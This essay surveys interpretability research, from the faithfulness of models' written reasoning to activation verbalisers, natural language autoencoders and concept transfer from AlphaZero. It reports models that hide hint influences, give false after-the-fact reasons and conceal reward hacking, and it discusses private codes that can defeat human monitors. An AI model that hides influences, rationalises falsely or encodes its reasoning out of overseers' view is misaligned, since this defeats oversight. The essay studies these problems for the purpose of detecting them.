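The conflict may depend on what developers reward. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training a model only to answer correctly made its written reasoning less legible. Training it to rely on that reasoning tended to make the text easier to follow. An AI rater gave the scores, and the drop from training on correctness alone was only 2.1 points, so it is worth checking whether people notice the difference. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes another automatic measure, based on whether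 a weaker model can continue a partial text. That could matter where weaker models supervise stronger ones, but it is little evidence of whether Ruth could follow the text.

Another option is to leave the reasoning text as it is and show people something else. Bhambri and colleagues recommend separate explanations for users, and note that OpenAI's gpt-oss models already produce a summary for people alongside the reasoning text. *ReTrace (2025)* turns the text into interactive diagrams. In a controlled study, people understood the reasoning more accurately and with less effort using the diagrams than reading the raw text. Their tasks included describing the model's strategy and estimating how much of the text was checking.

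Both remedies make the text more readable, but neither shows which parts the model used. A summary can also introduce errors, as the fluent paragraph about the 34-year-old tenant did.

### Influences that models leave out

No reader can find an influence that the model's written reasoning leaves out. Researchers look for such omissions by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a statement that a professor favours a particular wrong answer. If the model chooses that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

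Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models questions containing hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted answer. In more than half of these cases, the final answer didn't mention the hint. In 11.8%, neither the answer nor the reasoning text mentioned it. Some of those may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint, so the true rate of omission could be lower.

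Where models acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. When they followed a professor's opinion, they acknowledged it in both the reasoning text and the answer 58.8% of the time. When the hint involved unethically obtained information, they mentioned it only in the reasoning text in 62.7% of cases, so users who couldn't see that text wouldn't learn about the hint.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, instead tested an influence that was definitely in the reasoning text. They asked models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. Then they inserted an instruction to leave him out into the reasoning text, written as if by the model. The reason given was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have used his name). Afterwards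 they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

| Model | Still listed the item: extreme / plausible reason | Admitted the inserted reason: extreme / plausible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time. This is strong evidence that models use their reasoning text. But when asked why they had left the item out, they usually gave a reason other than the inserted sentence, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

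The rate at which DeepSeek-R1 admitted the plausible reason may be understated. The researchers seem to have asked the follow-up question after every answer, including those that still listed the item and so had no omission to explain. If all its admissions came from answers that omitted the item, it admitted the plausible reason for about 63% of those answers. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

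It's also debatable whether a model should give a sentence as its own reason when somebody else inserted it. The models did treat the sentence as their own while writing their lists, with phrases like "I should avoid Lincoln", but they attributed the same instruction to the user when it appeared in the user's message. The study covers three open models and one kind of question, so the rates may not carry over to loan decisions. Still, the lender shouldn't rely on asking its model afterwards why it refused Ruth, because the text the model wrote before deciding is better evidence than its later account.

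Training can make a model's written reasoning worse evidence of how it reached its answer. The Gemini 4 Argon safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small Google training run that acted directly on the reasoning text. In that run, the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### What a reader may conclude

A good reason to read the text anyway is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it has to write down results that it will need later. Inserting a sentence into the text can change the model's answer, and most models that follow a hint mention it somewhere. The text may be incomplete and easy to misread, but it very likely contains some useful information about the computation.

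Lee and colleagues found some evidence of this in models' remarks about their own work. In mathematics and science problems, 78.1% of the steps that a model went on to approve of were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it expressed uncertainty about and 45.6% of those it criticised. A remark such as "I'm not sure about this" is therefore a reasonable cue to check a step, although the step may well be right.

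The presence of something in a model's written reasoning also seems to be better evidence than its absence. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a model had to recommend either honesty or deception. Another model read its reasoning, cut off before the decision, and predicted the recommendation. It correctly identified about 97% of the texts that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception. The study concludes that the text is an unreliable guide. But because half the texts led to deception, these figures imply that predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time and predictions of honesty only about 67%. A text that sounds honest is therefore much weaker evidence than one that sounds deceptive.

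A reader who finds a mistake in the text can conclude less about the final answer than they might expect. Lee and colleagues traced the incorrect steps in three reasoning models' texts and found that 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% contributed to a correct answer, and 14.4% to a wrong one. They inferred these connections from how the text reads, which may not match how the model used it, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

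A reader can also judge the text as an argument, without knowing anything about the model. If a proof in the text is valid, its conclusion is true however the model reached it. Ruth can likewise check the facts in the reasoning text for her case. If it gets her income wrong, she has a good reason to ask the lender to look again, even though she can't tell whether the error affected the result.

She can't conclude that her card use caused the refusal, or that using less of her limit would reverse it. To find out, the lender could change the 80% on her application to 35% and run the model many times on both versions. If she suspects that her postcode counted against her, its absence from the written reasoning is only weak evidence that it didn't. The lender could test that by changing only the postcode.

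## Turning a network's internal activity into plain words

If Ruth's postcode counts against her in the lender's model but the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it, the model's activations, the numbers it computes with, should still contain some trace of the postcode's influence. Researchers have found several ways to read activations. Some produce diagrams of the model's computation that only specialists can use, while others produce fluent English, which may be no more reliable than the model's written reasoning.

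### Neurons, features and circuits

The simplest thing to examine is a neuron, a single number in the network that changes with the input. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so several concepts share a neuron.

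To separate the concepts mixed together in a network's activations, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a small selection of internal features. Training doesn't label these features, so someone has to work out what each one means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists several known faults: some features never activate, some duplicate each other, and a sparse autoencoder trained from a different random seed can produce different features. A diagram built from these features therefore depends partly on chance, even when the model it describes stays the same.

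Single neurons may be easier to interpret than this approach assumes. They are also part of the model itself, so retraining an analysis tool doesn't change them. But explaining why the model refused Ruth would take much more than knowing what each neuron does.

A circuit shows how a network's parts work together. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) traced a known circuit in GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million parameters. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Munigety copied activations from one run into another that used different names, and checked which copies changed the answer. Copying the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between words, alone restored the model's full preference for the original name.

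Munigety found fifteen features that each responded strongly to a particular name, but the model still chose correctly on 98% of prompts after he removed them all. The features that singled out a name most sharply tended to have less effect on the answer. A feature can therefore respond to "Mary" without the model needing it to say "Mary". This is one researcher's study of a tiny model, but it shows why labelling a feature accurately isn't enough to explain the model's answer.

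Researchers can also draw a graph of which features influenced which others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes how researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This explanation is easy to follow, and swapping the feature tested it. But the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, and each graph takes a lot of human work.

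Most findings about a network's internals are hard to use. Suppose a hospital's image classifier misses a tumour, and researchers report that two of its layers interact. The radiologist needs to know which tissue the classifier misjudged, or how often it fails on scans like this one, and the finding covers neither. It doesn't help most developers either, because layers pass their results to one another and some interaction is expected. The finding doesn't identify a fault in the training data or a change that would fix the error.

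### Asking questions about activations

An activation verbaliser skips the diagram. It is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built verbalisers that answer questions. An Activation Oracle works as follows:

1. The researchers run the target model on a text and record its activations at one layer.
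2. They write a question for the oracle, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", with a placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. At each placeholder, they add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length: h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. It had to describe hidden instructions given to the target model, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

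They then tested it on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internal activity. With another kind of secret, a coded instruction that the model followed but wouldn't reveal, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle was not trained on activations from these models, so its successes are good evidence that it read something from those activations. However, for one of the three kinds of secret in the study, a method that didn't use the model's internal activity did better than the oracle.

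A question can also suggest its own answer. If the lender asks an oracle whether the model held Ruth's postcode against her, a plausible "yes" might come from the activations or from the oracle's general knowledge of lending. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found both problems in oracles they trained. Rewording a question shifted the scores by around 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's reply to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

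### How a Natural Language Autoencoder works

Their own method, the Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA), needs no question. It uses two adapted copies of the target model:

1. The researchers record an activation h while the target model reads a text.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
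4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

The training objective is to minimise

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, earning more reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

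FVE = 1 − L / (error from always guessing the average activation)

Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The objective alone wouldn't keep the descriptions readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on short texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from the style it had learned, so the style of the descriptions comes partly from another model's guesses.

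In several cases, the descriptions led the researchers to an explanation that they could check in another way.

| What happened | What the descriptions suggested | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian | The model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied | They found training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language |
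| A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, but the model reported the right answer, 491 | The model had already worked out 491 | A graph of influence showed the earlier answer outweighing the tool's result |
| The model ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme before starting the second line | They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation and used the difference to steer the model, which worked about half the time |

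The Russian case shows the advantage of a description that doesn't depend on a question. A developer would be unlikely to ask whether the model took the user to be Russian, but the description included this anyway, and the developer could then fix the data.

Describing activations takes a lot of computing, because each one needs a description of up to about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens, so someone has to choose which parts of a long conversation to describe.

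### Confabulation

Many descriptions also contain false statements. In one example, the target model read a passage about Korean historical records, and the description mentioned a particular chronicle that didn't appear in the passage. This is confabulation, in which an activation verbaliser presents a false statement as if it came from the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fitted the subject of the text. Broad themes were more often right than names, quotations and other details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring positions. They therefore recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and treating single claims with suspicion.

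As training continued, the NLAs rebuilt activations more accurately, and their descriptions became somewhat more informative on tests with known answers. But the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat, and the quality of the writing fell. If accurate reconstruction depended on every claim being true, false claims should have become rarer.

The researchers tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims in the descriptions. On average, deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did. The difference was too noisy to be much help in judging individual claims, so the reconstructor was a weak detector at best.

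All of these were claims about the text, which a reader can check. If a description of the lender's model mentions late payments that Ruth never made, she can use her application to show that this is wrong. But neither she nor the loan officer can use the application to check a claim that the model rates people from her district as less trustworthy.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

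The public announcement, Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, calls an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026, argues that this is the wrong test. Its argument has five steps:

1. A description can identify an activation, which means picking it out from other activations. It can also characterise the activation by saying what it does in the model's computation.
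2. To rebuild an activation, the reconstructor only needs to know which one it is.
3. The score measures how close the rebuilt activation comes to the original.
4. A characterisation therefore earns credit if its wording moves the result closer, whether or not it is true.
5. A true and a false characterisation can get the same score, so a high score doesn't show that a description is right about what the activation does.

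The paper gives a hypothetical description that makes two claims. The first is that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If those words alone are enough to rebuild the activation, removing the second claim would not change the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not change the score either.

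The same problem arises when everything in a description is true. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that needed only Texas would give them equal scores.

In the extreme case, the descriptions could be a private code. Suppose an NLA for the lender's model writes "violet kettle" whenever an activation represents heavy card use, and "nine quiet spoons" whenever it represents punctual payment. If the reconstructor decodes these phrases correctly, it rebuilds every activation perfectly, but neither Ruth nor the loan officer learns anything. The code could also use sensible phrases with their meanings swapped, so that Ruth's description reads "always pays on time" because she uses most of her card limit. This would be worse than nonsense because people would believe it.

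Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let AV be the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor, and σ any code that replaces each possible description with a different one, so that σ⁻¹ decodes it. If the verbaliser's output goes through the code and the reconstructor decodes it before reading, the whole process is

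(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means "applied after". The code cancels out, so the rebuilt activations and their score are exactly the same as before. What a human reader sees has changed completely.

Private codes can also arise without anyone designing them. In early experiments that skipped the initial training on Claude's texts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some descriptions turn into garble while the reconstruction score rose. They found little sign of a code in their finished NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French should have broken a code that relied on exact wording, but these changes reduced the scores only slightly. The tests wouldn't necessarily catch a false description, though, because paraphrasing or translating a false claim doesn't change its meaning.

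The best reply to the October argument is that editing a description can change what the model does. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that this shows a causal link, but not that it settles what the activation is. The activation might be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and steering could work in each case.

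This matters most when nobody can check the truth independently. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned compromising facts about an engineer who was going to shut it down. It didn't blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across a range of evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions generally became less common when they made the prompts more realistic. That supports the idea that the activations reflect something about artificial situations, but it doesn't show whether the model suspects a test or only represents that the prompt looks like an exam question.

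The October paper makes three practical recommendations. NLA descriptions should separate identifying claims from characterising claims. Researchers should test characterisations by changing the activation and checking whether the model behaves as the description predicts. They should also publish the rate of confabulation on claims that people can check, and demand stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm. These recommendations seem sensible, particularly because readers can't tell from the fluent descriptions which parts anyone has tested. Following them would make NLAs slower to use, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check their main findings in other ways.

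### Do descriptions add anything to the text?

A description is useful only if it contains something a person couldn't learn more easily by reading the conversation. Many tests don't show that it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their main tests with known answers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) cites earlier work showing that many benchmarks for verbalisers don't require access to the model's internals.

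Denamganaï tested how much of the text's content the descriptions preserve, using the publicly released NLAs for two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, he wrote short true statements and up to eight false versions of each that changed one or two details. A language model then tried to identify the true statement from either the NLA's description or the conversation itself.

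Some true statements might stand out even without evidence, so Denamganaï also measured how well the judge did with a description or transcript from an unrelated conversation. He reports the gain over this baseline as

gain = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A gain of 0% means the evidence didn't help, and 100% means it led to perfect answers. For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with an unrelated one, an improvement of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, so the gain was about 12%. For Gemma, it was about 25%. When the judge had the conversation itself, the gain was between 92% and 100%.

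The descriptions were much more useful when the false statements came from other conversations, so that the judge only had to recognise the subject. This fits the October argument, since the descriptions conveyed the gist of the conversation but were poor evidence about its details. A private code doesn't seem to be the main reason, because for Qwen, a reconstructor from an unrelated NLA could use the descriptions about as well as the one trained with them.

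No description could have beaten the transcript in that test, because the transcript contained all the answers. Denamganaï therefore ran another test where the transcript didn't contain them. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes the model would have chosen that option anyway. These cases look the same in the transcript, and the only way to tell them apart is to run the model again without the hint. Ruth's question about her postcode has the same form.

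A linear probe, a simple weighted sum trained to answer one question, could detect from the activations whether the hint had changed the answer. But the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them gained no more than 8%. An Activation Oracle, asked only to describe the text, didn't match the probe either. Asking it directly about the hint might have worked better, but the question could also have suggested an answer.

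Other tests show that descriptions can reveal things the text doesn't. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models trained to conceal a secret word. They gave the same prompt to the secret-keeping model and the original, subtracted one activation from the other, and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the models, the descriptions included the secret word. The NLA was trained only on the original model, so it couldn't have learned the secret in training. The most useful activations came from positions before the user's prompt, so the prompt couldn't have revealed the word.

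The same study tested whether descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give something close to "queen". When the researchers took the activations at the words themselves, the NLAs' descriptions named the expected word 80–87% of the time across four models. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The descriptions therefore depend on what is in the activations, even if many of their details are wrong.

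Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about the flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Without access to the training data, an auditing program could discover this using an NLA, but not reliably using the other tools in the comparison. This result is a little less convincing than the secret-word experiment because the NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its mention of the Oxford study may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations.

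Secrets that researchers plant during training may be unusually easy to find, because the training changes the model in a consistent direction. The hint, by contrast, had to influence only one answer, as a postcode might in Ruth's case, and the descriptions failed in that test. But those results come from small models, and the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 may do better.

### Training the model to make descriptions checkable

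Dingeto's July 2026 paper proposes changing the model instead of improving the verbaliser. It starts with an audit of Qwen's released NLA. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions, changed each to a false alternative, and checked whether the reconstruction became worse. For a description z and a claim c, the drop is

Δ(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

where r is the reconstruction score. The claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a small threshold. Only about 2% of the claims were grounded, although the descriptions as a whole scored 0.84 out of 1. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but hiding their content words ruined the scores, so the general subject was doing most of the work.

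The 2% is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases in a control where Dingeto knew that the activation contained the topic. It also doesn't measure how many claims are true, since a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction, or false and still affect it.

Dingeto found many grounded but false claims in small artificial tasks where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five runs with ordinary training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the wording was false but changing it damaged the reconstruction. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that hadn't trained with that verbaliser, changing the coded claims mostly stopped affecting the reconstruction, while changing the true ones still affected it.

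Rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims didn't solve the problem, because the verbaliser learned to raise its score by merging and rearranging sentences without grounding more of its claims. Training the target model to produce activations closer to their reconstructions was worse, because it erased existing information.

The method that worked, called RECAP, adds simple predictors to the target model during training. Each one has to recover a chosen fact from the activation, such as whether a particular word appeared in the recent text. The model then minimises

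L = L(language) + w × L(predictors)

where L(language) is its usual error in predicting text, L(predictors) is the error in recovering the chosen facts, and w sets how much those facts matter. Afterwards, an auditor trains new probes on the activations and uses them to check the verbaliser's claims. The new probes are important because the original predictors might have developed a code with the model.

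In the artificial tasks, descriptions of the chosen facts became almost perfectly accurate and the private codes disappeared. Dingeto then tried it on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with these results:

| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the words stated in descriptions that were in the text | 6% | 44% |
| Share of the relevant words in the text that descriptions mentioned | 7% | 29% |
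| Chance that a probe rates a true claim above a false one | 82% | 96% |
| The same, after an adversary edits descriptions to hide false claims | 51% | 95% |

With 64 chosen words, any loss in the model's language ability was too small to distinguish from zero. The probes improved much more than the descriptions, in which more than half of the stated words were still wrong. An auditor who uses RECAP should therefore trust the probes more than the descriptions. RECAP helps only with the chosen words. For other words, it gave the auditor no advantage when an adversary had edited the descriptions.

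Developers can't add RECAP to a finished model without training it further, and the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of later training unless they keep the predictors. Dingeto tested RECAP only on models with up to 160 million parameters, so nobody knows how well it would work on a current chatbot.

More importantly for Ruth, a probe could confirm that the lender's model represents her postcode, but not that the model uses it. In Dingeto's experiments, changing the activations that held the chosen facts barely altered the model's behaviour. The lender would also have to decide in advance which facts to make readable, so RECAP can't help with a concept that nobody thought to include or can name.

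## Machine concepts that have no human word

Some concepts a model uses may have no human name. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures this as two overlapping circles, one for the concepts humans have (H) and one for the concepts machines have (M). Most interpretability research focuses on the overlap, where human words already exist.

M and H do overlap. The chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that its activations contain many human chess concepts. Evidence for the part of M outside H is less direct. The usual example is the 37th move of a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished the commentators, but it doesn't prove that AlphaGo had a new concept, because the program may only have calculated further ahead than people can.

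### Why the nearest word can mislead

When researchers find a pattern in a network's activations, they usually give it the closest human label. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept this as a reasonable first label but worry that it encourages people to assume the neuron matches human ideas of sentiment in every other way. They would call the machine's version "sentiment-M", as a reminder that the differences are still unknown.

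Suppose researchers find a pattern in the lender's network that lowers the scores of 100 applicants. A loan officer would call 90 of them overstretched, so the researchers label the pattern "overstretched". The other ten, including Ruth, put all their spending on one card and pay it off every month. If the lender tells Ruth that she looks overstretched, this may mislead her into sending payslips to prove that she can afford the loan, but payslips won't affect the pattern.

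An invented label would not have misled her, but it would not have told her anything either until somebody taught her what it meant.

### The argument for new words

The case that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim make has five steps:

1. Humans and machines divide up the world into different concepts.
2. Understanding a machine means learning its concepts, and controlling it means teaching it ours. Both are problems of communication.
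3. Existing words stand for human concepts, so they fit machine concepts poorly.
4. People solve this problem among themselves by coining words, such as "doomscrolling". A successful word is general enough to reuse, specific enough to be informative, and easy to combine with other words.
5. Researchers should therefore create new words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

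They take the first step as a premise. One objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They reply that people still can't make sense of adversarial examples, and that machines with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap. The second reply is weaker, because a machine could outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster.

The third step is the most doubtful. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that a long enough description in ordinary words may be able to convey any concept, but say that this would be cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time you wanted to mention one. This concession weakens the claim in their title. If a description is always possible, people can understand AI with their existing vocabulary, only more slowly. New words would then be a convenience, though possibly an important one for readers with little time.

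They also answer researchers who want a complete map of a network's parts instead of new words. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the small worm *C. elegans* but still don't properly understand how it works.

### How to train a new word into a model

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a word as follows:

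1. They create an embedding e for the new word, starting from random numbers or a copy of an existing word's embedding.
2. They write prompts x that use the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer".
3. They pair each prompt with a response y⁺ that shows the intended concept and a response y⁻ that doesn't.
4. They adjust e, and nothing else in the model, to minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻), where the loss L is smaller when the model favours y⁺ more strongly over y⁻.

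Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

Two of their three demonstrations taught Gemma, a Google language model, a new word for a human concept. With ordinary wording, Gemma never met requests for long answers of a given length. It met them much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. The other new word stood for variety. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma kept choosing 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the right number within 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

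Only the third demonstration tried to convey a machine concept to humans. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they used the word in place of "good" and asked for an "extremely" good answer, Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe. When they asked for the opposite, it refused to give one. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. This suggests that Gemma rates refusals lower, but the researchers could already see that from its scores, so it isn't clear what they learned from the word.

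### Later tests of the method

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts. The researchers also asked the model what each new word meant. A second model condensed its replies into a description, which the researchers put into the prompt in place of the word. They measured how far the word and the description each moved the model from its usual behaviour (0%) to the behaviour in the training examples (100%). The table shows the results for five of the concepts.

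| Intended behaviour | New word | Description | Model's first synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The model's descriptions worked impressively well, given that it had never seen a definition of the words. But the score measures what a description makes a model do, which can differ from what a reader learns from it. For example, the description for wrong answers included a request for random strings of characters, although a wrong answer can be fluent.

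One of the stranger synonyms was "lack", which the model suggested for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the model's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened the replies of another Google model. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym, because it works on models but makes no sense to people. It resembles the private codes that activation verbalisers can develop.

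In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with plain English instructions on another model, Mistral 7B. For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers that a young schoolchild could follow, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%. The same instructions had produced the training examples, so they were hard to beat. Still, a new word seems to add little when people can already describe what they want.

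Using both words together reduced the scores to 84.5% and 23.4%, which weakens the claim that new words combine like ordinary ones. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations when they trained three words jointly.

These tests mostly used concepts that people already had, and the scores came from counting words or from AI judges. They are good evidence that a new word can control a model, but they don't show that a person can learn a machine's concept from such a word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) moves further from teaching people machine concepts, since it trains new words to limit what a model learns from harmful examples.

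### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn machine concepts comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that somebody can pass on to help another player solve a task, and assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activations.

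AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. The researchers collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these probably involved something it had learned late in training. For each position they compared the line of play that the search chose with worse lines that it rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v that would

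minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

- zₜ⁺ is the network's activation after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ is the same for a rejected line. Each contains d numbers.
- v · z multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It measures how strongly the concept is present.
- Minimising the sum sets most of the numbers in v to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

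A concept that satisfies this condition is more strongly present in the line AlphaZero chose. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. (A v made up entirely of zeros would satisfy the formula as printed, so the actual calculation presumably also required a positive gap.)

This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two ways. They first tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

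The second filter was novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games. They tried to rebuild each v from the main patterns in each set, and calculated

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

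The novelty score measures whether a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. A human may still have thought of a concept that scores well, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then taught 13 of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

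Each player studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
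| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

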